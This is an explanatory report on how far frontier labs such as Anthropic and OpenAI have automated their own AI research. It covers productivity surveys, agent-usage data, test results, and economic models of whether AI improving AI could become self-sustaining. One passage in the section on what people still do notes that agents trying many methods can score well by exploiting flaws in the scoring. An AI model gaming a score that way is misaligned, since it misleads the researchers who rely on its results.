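# Automated AI Research: Its Effects on Competition Between AI Labs and on the Economy

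## What is automated AI research, and why does it have economic effects?

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do AI research and engineering work that people used to do. It ranges from a chatbot finding a bug in a researcher's code to a system that could design and train its own successor without human help. No company had reported building such a system by autumn 2026. The companies that matter most here are frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train AI models at or near the best current level of ability.

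Much of the economy already uses AI models for work, so anything that speeds up their development could change who sells them, what they cost and what everyone else uses them for. The labs have published a good deal about automation within their own companies, but there is far less evidence about its effects on competition, growth or jobs. Most claims about those effects rest on economic models and argument.

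### How a frontier lab makes a better model

A new model comes out of a large training run, in which many thousands of chips adjust the model's numbers (its parameters) until it predicts text well. Later stages reward it for finishing tasks correctly. Most of the human work comes before the large training run. *Research acceleration* (2026) is OpenAI's account of how its researchers use AI agents, which are systems that carry out many steps by themselves, such as writing code and then running it. It describes the labour-intensive work of getting each improvement into a core model. Researchers come up with a change, write tests to judge it and software to try it at scale, and watch for bugs and unsafe behaviour. If the results are good, they add the change to the core training run. A failure at any step can delay the rest.

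Suppose a team suspects that a different ordering of the training data would help. It trains some small models with the new ordering and some without, then repeats the comparison with larger models. If the new ordering produces the same test scores with half the training compute (computing power), and the advantage does not fade as the models grow, the lab has doubled its algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency refers to how little training compute a lab needs to reach a given level of ability. The lab can now train an equally capable model with half the compute, or use as much compute as before to train a better one.

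*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025, splits the work of AI research by job. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide which ideas get computing power. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs and assemble datasets. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives a finer breakdown in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after the standard US catalogue of jobs and their tasks. It lists over sixty tasks in six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating.

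Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in his 2026 essay *Automating AI Research* that AI research doesn't require much brilliance. He grants that a new idea occasionally changes the field, as the transformer did (the network design behind today's leading language models). But mostly, he says, people take a system that works, make it bigger, see what breaks, fix it and make it bigger again. If he is right, AI could take over most of the work without coming up with ideas as important as the transformer.

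### What goes in

The inputs to AI research are researchers, data and compute. Researchers supply ideas, judgement and labour. Models learn from data, which includes text, code, images and practice tasks that a computer can grade. AI already helps to make this data. One lab employee at the Georgetown workshop had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand such practice environments, far more than he could have built himself.

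Labs use compute in three ways. Training compute makes the model that the lab will release. Experiment compute runs the trials that test research ideas. Inference compute runs existing models for paying customers and, increasingly, for the lab's own staff. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of inference compute a day on agents. A lab that automates its research therefore gets labour from chips that it might otherwise have used to train models or serve customers. Labs can reassign chips fairly easily. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026, increases in compute for other models offset about 85 percent of Astra's decrease in the following week.

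More of one input does not make up fully for a shortage of another. A lab with ten thousand automated researchers and few spare chips would mostly accumulate untested ideas, and OpenAI itself thinks compute may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease. Economists put a number on this with elasticity, the percentage change in an output that a one percent change in one input causes. If one percent more experiment compute makes algorithmic efficiency improve half a percent faster, with everything else fixed, the elasticity is 0.5. For large changes the effect compounds. At a constant elasticity of 0.5, doubling the compute multiplies the pace by 2^0.5, or about 1.41, and it takes four times the compute to double the pace. (The 0.5 is only an illustration.)

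### Degrees of automation

The word "automation" covers three situations. In the first, AI may assist a person by speeding up parts of work that the person still directs and checks. In the second, it may carry out assigned tasks, with a person setting the goal and approving the result but doing little of the work in between. The third is full automation, in which AI runs the whole process, including choosing what to research.

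Epoch AI grades each task on its list from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it end to end with little or no human involvement). At 2, AI "assists". At 3, it "collaborates", doing large chunks under close direction, and at 4 it "leads", doing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Anthropic has described its own research in similar terms. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026), the company put 26 percent of its model research and development at the "leads" level in August 2026 and said that Claude was not yet working completely autonomously. Because each task is graded separately, a lab could in principle reach 5 on nearly every task and still fall short of full automation if people still chose the research questions.

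That choice may be the hardest part to hand over. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Clark co-wrote, considers the objection that picking the right problems matters most in research, and admits that nobody knows whether today's training methods can produce that judgement. It replies that progress would compound anyway, because people who only set directions could each steer much more work than before. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made a similar point when it criticised one of Anthropic's risk reports for overlooking that AI research could speed up substantially before it is fully automated.

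In the strict sense, "recursive self-improvement" means AI systems designing and building their own more capable successors. But ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) found that some companies use the phrase for any contribution AI makes to improving models, and in that loose sense it has been going on for years. Neither sense implies self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without more outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power. Even a fully automated lab might advance at a steady pace if each improvement were harder to find than the last.

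### Two yardsticks

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete with a stated reliability, usually 50 percent. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, not the time the model takes. METR estimates the horizon by testing models on tasks for which the human working time is known. Models tend to complete the short tasks and fail more often as the tasks get longer. Clark gives a horizon of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. A model that fails half the time on 12-hour tasks still needs someone to check its work.

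Anthropic puts the recent doubling time at roughly four months, down from seven, which means growing eightfold in a year instead of a little over threefold. For Claude Mythos Preview, in spring 2026, METR could say only "at least" 16 hours, because its test set had hardly any longer tasks. Epoch AI's more fundamental criticism is that the tasks are too tidy, and that none resembles running five projects at once in a million lines of code with no clear standard of success.

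The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score for a model's general ability, which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks (standard tests). One benchmark can't rank good models once they all pass it. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software faults, the best score rose from about 2 percent in late 2023 to 93.9 percent in 2026. The ECI addresses this by estimating how hard each benchmark is along with how able each model is. If model A scores 90 percent on an easy test and 20 percent on a hard one, and model B scores 40 percent on the hard test without taking the easy one, B gets the higher ECI. A single score also hides uneven ability, as when a model is superb at code and mediocre at everything else.

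### Where the idea came from, and when the labs expect it

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the basic argument in an essay published in 1965. He described a machine that could outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". He did not show how quickly each step would follow the last, and people still argue about that.

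AI labs now set target dates for automating research. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 (quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met the first target. Its "intern" is a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The "researcher", as Kahn (2026) describes it in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, would set its own research questions and need less supervision.

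In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI might be only one to two years from the point where one generation of models builds the next autonomously. His colleague Clark is a little more cautious, giving a probability of about 60 percent by the end of 2028 and 30 percent for 2027. Clark did not favor an earlier date because, when he wrote, AI had not yet shown transformative creativity in research. He expects a proof of concept on a smaller model first, since frontier models cost much more and require the work of many people. If it has not happened by the end of 2028, he thinks today's approach probably has a fundamental deficiency that people will have to invent something new to overcome.

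These dates are for different events. OpenAI describes its planned researcher as working under human supervision, so the company could meet its March 2028 target without coming close to full automation. Clark means research with no people involved. He told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that people would be able to ask such a system to make a better version of itself, and it would do so on its own. All three men help run companies that benefit from the expectation of automated research, though they also see internal results that outsiders do not. The experts whom Toner and colleagues convened disagreed on whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or level off.

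### From faster research to economic effects

Faster research could affect the economy by changing how much it costs labs to compete, how far ahead of rivals the leading labs are, how long products last, and how widely AI is adopted outside the labs. Any one of these effects could fail to occur even if the others do.

Epoch AI's 2025 forecast, *AI in 2030*, projected that if current trends continued, the largest models of 2030 would need hundreds of billions of dollars of investment and a thousand times the compute of the largest models in 2025. Automated research could make it even harder for small companies to compete if staying at the frontier comes to require a huge number of research agents and the chips to run them. It could also help them, because better algorithms reduce the cost of reaching any given level of ability. If these algorithms spread quickly, the cost of entry may not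 rise at all for a company willing to stay slightly behind the frontier.

A lead can mean two things, and automation may affect them differently. The lag is the number of months by which one developer's best model trails another's. The capability gap is how much better one model is than the other on the same date. If the leader gains 10 ECI points a year and a rival follows the same path six months behind, the gap is 5 points. If both then move three times as fast and the lag stays at six months, the gap grows to 15. The leader may also lengthen the lag, since labs often use a new model in their own research before they release it. Spillovers work in the opposite direction, passing one developer's advances to others through publication, staff moves, imitation or theft. Two routes are distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and open-weight models, whose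 trained parameters anyone can download and run. If spillovers are strong enough, research could speed up everywhere without putting anyone further ahead.

A lab can earn back the cost of training a model only while customers still want it. If better models come out twice as often, the lab has roughly half as long to recover the cost of each one. Faster research may not shorten that time, however, because labs may keep their newest models for internal use, and customers may stay with an older model that meets their needs.

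Of the steps between automated AI research and its economic effects, adoption outside the labs is the longest and probably the least certain. AI research suits automation unusually well because a computer can quickly check whether a piece of training code runs faster. Skill at such easily checked tasks may not carry over to the varied work of a hospital or a building firm, though Anthropic expects it to carry over at least to other sciences. Even then, the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole, a rule known in computing as Amdahl's law. Anthropic ran into this limit when its staff began producing code faster than people could review it. Outside software, the slow parts are often much slower. A drug that needs two years of laboratory work and eight years of trials and approval would still take eight years to reach patients if AI cut the laboratory work to nothing.

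## How much of their research have the leading labs automated?

AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic, and it does a growing share of the work of running experiments at both Anthropic and OpenAI. People still choose what to research and decide which results to believe. It is harder to say how much of the whole job AI has taken over, because nearly all the figures come from the companies themselves. Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent*, pointed out that nobody had audited the figures Anthropic published in June 2026, and that they came out days after the company filed to go public. Anthropic also sells coding tools, so it has an interest in showing how much its own programmers get out of them. Still, it published caveats that make several of its figures look less impressive.

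### Code at Anthropic

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. Its share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released Claude Code, a tool that lets the model edit and run code by itself. Anthropic's leaders have publicly given a figure of 90 percent or more, which also includes scripts and experimental code. As a count of lines, 80 percent is probably too low, since Anthropic can't trace every line to its author and other software generated some of the rest. The count doesn't measure the work of deciding what code was needed and checking that it was right.

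Engineers have also been merging far more code. The number of lines merged per engineer per day stayed about constant from 2021 to 2024, then rose to eight times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Line counts are an unreliable measure of productivity because a careful engineer may fix a bug by deleting ten lines where a model would add two hundred.

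Together, the two figures mean that most of Claude's code is extra output rather than a replacement for code engineers used to write. An engineer who merged 100 lines a day in 2024 would now merge 800, with Claude writing at least 640 of them. Even if 100 of Claude's lines replaced the engineer's original output, the other 540 would be extra. Some of the extra work is clearly useful. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer overseeing it estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not have happened otherwise, so it should not be counted as four years of labour saved.

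Anthropic has a Claude model review records of coding sessions to judge whether the code does what people wanted. A session passes if the agent clearly succeeded without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the pass rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such task, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than access to the computers, and in about two hours it found the obscure debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this would normally take two or three days.

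A model that grades a similar model's work may miss mistakes that it would make itself, and a session can pass even if the code wasn't worth writing. The difficulty of the work engineers give the tool also varies from month to month, which changes the pass rate for reasons unrelated to ability. Anthropic's staff don't fully agree on the quality of Claude's code, but many think it was worse than their own in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

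### How much faster researchers think they are

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway.

A fourfold rise in output is a large gain, because it requires AI to save three-quarters of the time the work used to take. Suppose a researcher spent 60 percent of each day on coding, and AI made the coding ten times faster without changing anything else. A day's work would now take 40 + 6 = 46 percent of a day, so output would rise about 2.2 times. Even if the coding took no time at all, output would rise only 2.5 times. A true fourfold gain would mean that AI was also saving a good deal of time on reading, thinking and meetings, or that coding had taken up far more of the day.

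*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, spells out one literal reading of the poll. On this reading, Anthropic would do equally well without any AI if its technical staff could somehow work four hours in every hour without tiring. The essay's author thinks a gain that large is very unlikely. Anthropic finds the overall claim plausible but expects that the true figure in March was somewhat lower than the poll suggests, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about what the question meant.

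METR had already criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for having too few respondents, questions that were too coarse and a framing that could affect the answers. It also doubted that people can answer such questions accurately, and its own 2025 trial supports that doubt. In the trial, 16 experienced developers did 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time and afterwards thought it had saved them 20 percent, but the tasks took 19 percent longer with AI.

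The slowdown finding is now out of date. The developers were using tools from early 2025, before agents could work by themselves for hours, and they knew their projects so well that they needed less help than most people would. But they misjudged their own speed by almost 40 percentage points on work they had just done, and there is no obvious reason why people would have become better at judging it since.

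METR has since tried to update the result with newer data, described in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Developers who had returned from the first trial took about 18 percent less time with AI, although the margin of error included no effect. The experiment had also become hard to run because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. They therefore held back some of the tasks on which they expected it to help most, which probably made the measured gain too small.

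Respondents to METR's 2026 survey reported a productivity multiple of 1.4 to 2, well below the median at Anthropic. These figures are self-reported, so they could be too high too. Part of the difference may be real, because Anthropic's researchers had a stronger model than the public did and knew how to use it.

By autumn, Anthropic staff were informally claiming a larger gain from internal models, of about 12 times, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't dismiss this, because her own very rough estimate, based on the company's overall rate of progress, is about 10. But METR's trial is a reason to trust the informal reports less than a measurement, and nobody has run a controlled trial inside a frontier lab with models this strong.

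### Tests with a fixed goal

Anthropic has better evidence on narrower questions. Whenever it releases a model, Anthropic gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing its correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

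On the same task, with the same checks, the best model's performance went from slightly below a skilled person's to far above it within a year. But the 52-fold speedup doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times faster. Anthropic explains that the size of the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Teams of engineers have probably worked for years on the code for a frontier training run, and most of the easy savings are gone.

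A more ambitious experiment gave agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Performance has a floor, which is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and a ceiling, which is how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. The score is the share of the gap that a method closes:

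share closed = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A method that reached 70 percent accuracy would close half the gap between a floor of 60 percent and a ceiling of 80 percent. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the actual gap in roughly a week, while the agents closed 97 percent. The agents came up with the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another as they went.

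The agents put in far more time than the people, working for 800 hours in total and using about $18,000 of computing power, whereas two people working a normal week would put in about 80 hours. That difference may not matter much to a lab, which can start more agents whenever it has the chips. The setup of the problem matters more. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, so the agents always had a score to raise and could discard whatever failed to raise it. Closing 97 percent of the gap on a small-scale version of a problem is a good research result, but the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, and someone still has to find out why.

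Anthropic has also tried to test models' judgement. It collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher working with Claude went in an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the tested model or the researcher had suggested the better step. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of the time. In April 2026, Mythos Preview won 64 percent, or about 17 more of the 129 comparisons.

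Anthropic had picked these moments because the person's choice left room for improvement, so they were the easiest to win. It ran the same test on 127 other moments in which the person's next move was already strong, and the models won only about 20 percent of the time. How a model would do over a whole project therefore depends on how often researchers make poor choices. If we guess, for illustration, that they make a poor choice one time in ten and a strong one otherwise, a model with win rates of 64 and 20 percent in the two tests would have the better idea about 24 percent of the time. A researcher might want a second opinion from such a model but not want to put it in charge.

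### OpenAI's research intern

When OpenAI announced its research intern in September 2026, Gear Live (2026) pointed out that the company had set and defined the goal, measured the results and judged its own success. OpenAI's post also doesn't give a pass mark, such as a minimum success rate on three-day tasks for the system to count as an intern. The announcement's credibility therefore depends on the data that came with it.

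The evidence had looked much weaker six months earlier. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*, from March 2026, reported that OpenAI's best model could solve only 8 percent of the tasks in a test based on the company's own research and engineering bottlenecks. These problems had held up OpenAI's staff, so a model could do badly on them and still be useful for everyday work.

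The September data show that in mid-August, agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every eight-hour day that someone in the research organisation worked. Before June, they had run for fewer hours in total than people worked. Kahn described the August figure as more than three days of research output for every human day, but OpenAI did not measure output. An agent that spends six hours on a wrong approach adds six hours to the total. The figure is also equivalent to only about one agent running around the clock for each person at work, since 3.1 eight-hour days is about 25 hours. Use is uneven, and a growing number of researchers run four or more agents at once.

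OpenAI also found that its researchers were running more experiments. In August, the number per active experimenter was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. Agents probably account for some of the increase, but OpenAI says that its available compute also grew significantly over the same period, and researchers with more compute would run more experiments even without agents.

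OpenAI sorted the agents' output by task, using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. In January most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. Researchers seem to ask agents for help before they ask colleagues. During 2026, attendance fell at several teams' office hours for people with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal channels for technical support also fell, and OpenAI does not think the questions moved to another channel run by people. This evidence is indirect, but it may be more informative than the count of agent hours, because researchers with broken experiments have little reason to stop asking for help unless they are getting it elsewhere.

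OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. From January to July, success rates generally rose in several of these groups. Over the last six months, though, people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's figure does not distinguish one-line reminders from complete changes of plan.

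The success rates may overstate the agents' abilities for two reasons. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and these probably include much of the work whose quality is hardest to judge. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, and they are likely to keep those they expect an agent to fail at. But as researchers come to trust the agents with less clearly defined work, the success rate could stay flat even as the agents improve.

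### Google DeepMind and the Chinese labs

Other frontier labs appear to have published much less. Transformer's only Google DeepMind example was a 2025 announcement that one of the company's models had made its own training more efficient. The system, AlphaEvolve, uses Google's Gemini models to propose changes to code and keeps those that score well on automatic tests. It made an important piece of Gemini's training software 23 percent faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1 percent. Anthropic's 52-fold speedup could likewise have a much smaller effect on a real training run if it applied to only a small part of the run.

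The Chinese company MiniMax said in March 2026 that its M2.7 model could handle 30 to 50 percent of the workflow of one of its research teams. That range can't be compared with Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26 percent of its model research and development, because the two companies didn't use the same list of tasks or the same standard for when AI has "handled" one. A lab that publishes nothing may have automated as much as Anthropic has, or hardly anything. The evidence covers two American companies in detail and almost no others, which makes it hard to tell whether automation is helping the leaders pull away from their rivals.

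### What people still do

At OpenAI, people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. The usage data is weak evidence for this. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote in August, but OpenAI measured this in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. A decision to drop a project can be one sentence long, so planning would make up a small share of the tokens even if agents did quite a lot of it.

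Some outside evidence about Anthropic comes from METR, whose staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment is mainly about whether overall progress has sped up, but METR also looked at what AI could do without people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training fully autonomously. Researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life", which suggested that such contributions could come soon. METR took no payment from Anthropic, which makes its judgement more credible than the company's own. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most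 informative, so outsiders have to take part of that judgement on trust.

Anthropic likewise says that Claude is still far behind skilled people at choosing goals, in both engineering and research. This fits the company's test results. Claude does best when someone has already set the goal and provided a way to score attempts, as in the speed test and the safety project. It is much less reliable when it has to decide which of several reasonable directions to take.

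Judging results is a separate job from choosing goals, and automation can make it harder. An agent that tries hundreds of methods will sometimes find one that scores well by luck or by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and a person has to notice. Anthropic has automated some of the checking too. Claude now reviews every proposed change to the company's codebase, and Anthropic calculated that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic's staff also produce far more new ideas and tools than the company can pursue, so deciding what to drop is now a larger part of their job.

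## How much would automation speed up AI progress?

Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast as before, and METR thinks AI is responsible for most of the current speed-up. This could be a one-off gain, of the kind any company gets from better tools, or the start of a process in which each improvement brings the next one sooner. Which of these it is depends on how strongly AI progress feeds back into AI research, and nobody has measured that well.

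### The feedback loop

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out the conditions under which AI progress would keep accelerating by itself. The lead author works at METR, and most of the others are academic economists. They start from a standard model of innovation, in which past discoveries affect how hard the next one is to find. In industries from farming to semiconductors, ideas have become harder to find, so companies have needed more and more research just to keep growth steady. For AI, the researchers add a feedback loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI does more of the research that finds better algorithms.

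In a common version of the model, the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, A, is proportional to

R^λ × A^(1−β)

R is research effort, which combines people, AI agents and experiment compute. λ is below 1 if researchers who work at the same time get in one another's way, and β is above 0 if ideas get harder to find. When R grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows λ/β times as fast as R. This ratio is the return to research. If a lab triples its research effort every year, its algorithmic efficiency also triples every year at a return of 1, but grows only about 1.7-fold a year at a return of 0.5.

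Now suppose a lab makes its algorithms one percent more efficient. Its AI becomes a little more capable, which adds a little to its research effort, and the extra effort eventually makes the algorithms more efficient again. If this second gain is larger than one percent, progress keeps speeding up even with the same number of researchers and chips. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is therefore

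return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

All three terms are elasticities. If the product is below 1, progress slows down unless the lab keeps adding people or chips.

Even full automation does not guarantee a product above 1. The elasticities can also change, so a lab could pass the threshold for a year or two and then drop below it.

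### Putting numbers into the loop

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the return to research is about 1. They use an estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) that the efficiency of pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, tripled each year. Staff at frontier labs and the supply of AI chips have also roughly tripled each year, so efficiency rose at about the same rate as research effort.

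To measure how efficiency affects capability, they compare models' ECI scores with their training compute. Models trained with twice the compute score about 4.5 points higher. Since they define capability as e raised to the power of the ECI, this gives an elasticity of 6.5. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect, since a lab can then train as if it had twice the chips.

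That leaves x, the effect of capability on research effort, for which there is almost no direct evidence. The condition becomes

1 × x × 6.5 > 1, so x > 0.15

Each extra ECI point would have to add about 15 percent to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have had to get about 15 percent more research done just by switching from one to the other.

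The best available guess at x is lower than that. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. If we take Anthropic's survey figure of a fourfold gain at face value, x is ln(4)/16, or about 0.09. The product of the three terms is then about 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires.

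Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Kwa (2026) argues that Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code implies that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output, if the code is as good and as concise as it used to be. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree. If output had exactly doubled, x would be only 0.04. It would be lower still if staff were reporting a fourfold gain in their own labour and not in finished research, because research also needs other inputs. If researchers' pay is a third of the cost, quadrupling their labour multiplies research effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, and x is 0.03.

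But all these figures are averages over more than a year in which AI went from barely helping to writing most of the code. Suppose that the first 10 of the 16 points raised output by only 50% and the last 6 accounted for the rest of the increase. Then x over those last 6 points would be 0.16, slightly above the threshold, even though the average was still 0.09. Cunningham and colleagues think x is rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

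The return to research is just as uncertain. Epoch AI more recently estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, including improvements made after pre-training. If research effort still grows threefold, the return to research is ln(10)/ln(3), or 2.1, and the threshold for x falls by half, so the fourfold gain is enough to reach it.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Return to research | Threshold for x | Is x = 0.087 enough? |
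|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3x | 1.0 | 0.154 | No |
| 10x | 3x | 2.1 | 0.073 | Yes |
| 10x | 4x | 1.7 | 0.093 | No, narrowly |
| 10x | 10x | 1.0 | 0.154 | No |

Research effort has probably grown more than threefold a year recently. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had risen a hundredfold in six months. Nobody outside the labs knows how much of total research spending goes to these agents, so it is hard to say how much they add to research effort. But a small addition would be enough to change the result. With efficiency growing tenfold a year, the result goes back to "no" once research effort grows faster than about 3.7-fold a year.

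The tenfold estimate also fits poorly with the record before late 2025. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year. With an elasticity of 6.5, the ECI should have risen by 16 to 18 points a year if algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, and by about 24 or 25 if it grew tenfold. It has actually risen about 15.5 points a year since early 2024, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI Data*, a summary of figures from April 2026. The pace METR found at Anthropic after October 2025 is closer to the tenfold prediction, so the higher estimate may describe recent progress better than it describes the period as a whole. However, compute figures for models since 2024 are uncertain, which makes this check uncertain too.

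### What a weaker loop would do

Automation can speed up progress a good deal without making it self-sustaining. If the product of the three terms is 0.5, a one percent gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of half a percent, then a quarter of a percent, and so on, for a total of two percent. In general, a product of p multiplies the original gain by 1/(1−p).

The same formula applies to the pace of progress. If the elasticities stay constant and labs keep adding people and chips at the old rate, capability eventually grows 1/(1−p) times as fast as it would with no feedback. A product of 0.5 doubles the pace, and a product of 0.8 multiplies it by five. The 0.56 from the first calibration would multiply the pace by about 2.3.

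The doubling at Anthropic is therefore about what a loop at half the threshold would eventually produce. A loop above the threshold would also pass through a doubling, so the two would look alike for a while. They would differ mainly in whether the pace kept rising.

### Does research run short of chips?

Every calculation so far treats the effect of capability on research effort as a fixed number. That effect could shrink sharply once agents have more ideas than the lab has chips to test. How soon this happens depends on whether agents can substitute more thinking for more experiments, for instance by designing and choosing experiments more carefully.

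Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily labour can replace compute. Suppose the two matter equally to begin with, and a lab gets a hundred times as much labour but no more compute. At σ = 2, its research effort rises about 30-fold. At σ = 1, it rises tenfold. At σ = 0.5, it almost doubles, and no amount of extra labour would more than double it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, so if labs can easily replace labour with compute, they should have bought much more compute per researcher. With this approach, Whitfill and Wu got a σ of 2.58, which means that labour and compute substitute for each other easily.

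They then assumed instead that what matters is the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its best models. Those experiments become more expensive as the models grow, even though each unit of compute gets cheaper. Under this assumption, σ came out at −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

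The two versions give opposite answers from the same 27 data points, one for each lab in each year. The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI has since estimated that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. The estimates of σ would still hold if the ratio were wrong by a constant factor, but it seems likely to have changed over the decade, in which case the estimate based on near-frontier experiments could be badly wrong. Whitfill and Wu explain well why σ matters, but their results are weak evidence for either value.

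A better test would randomly assign more staff to some research teams and more compute to others, then compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this but acknowledge that it would be expensive. Their cheapest alternative is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the people, twice the compute, or both.

### Do better algorithms need bigger training runs?

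A shortage of training compute could also weaken the loop. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, set out to explain an estimate by Ho and colleagues that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern language model, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same score. Most of the improvements made less than a twofold difference. All of them together made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network researchers used before the transformer. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Even with generous allowances for better data and other factors they hadn't tested, the total gain at small scale was less than 100-fold.

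Most of the missing gain seems to depend on model size. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as the researchers trained larger models. If that trend continued up to the compute budgets of 2023, switching from the LSTM to an early transformer would have made training 352 times as efficient. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and data increased efficiency by another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88 percent of the roughly 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues could account for.

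If future improvements work the same way, a lab with a million automated researchers and a fixed supply of chips would get little benefit from many of the best algorithms at the scale its chips allowed. It might not even recognise them, because a method that looks mediocre in a small experiment can be much better in a large one.

The extrapolation is long, because the largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and the study stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning became a large part of training. Ho and colleagues had also looked for gains that grow with scale and found them negligible. But they fitted curves to results from models trained by many groups, whereas Gundlach and colleagues compared designs directly under the same conditions. The direct comparison is better evidence that the effect exists, though it is less informative about how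 large the effect is at the frontier.

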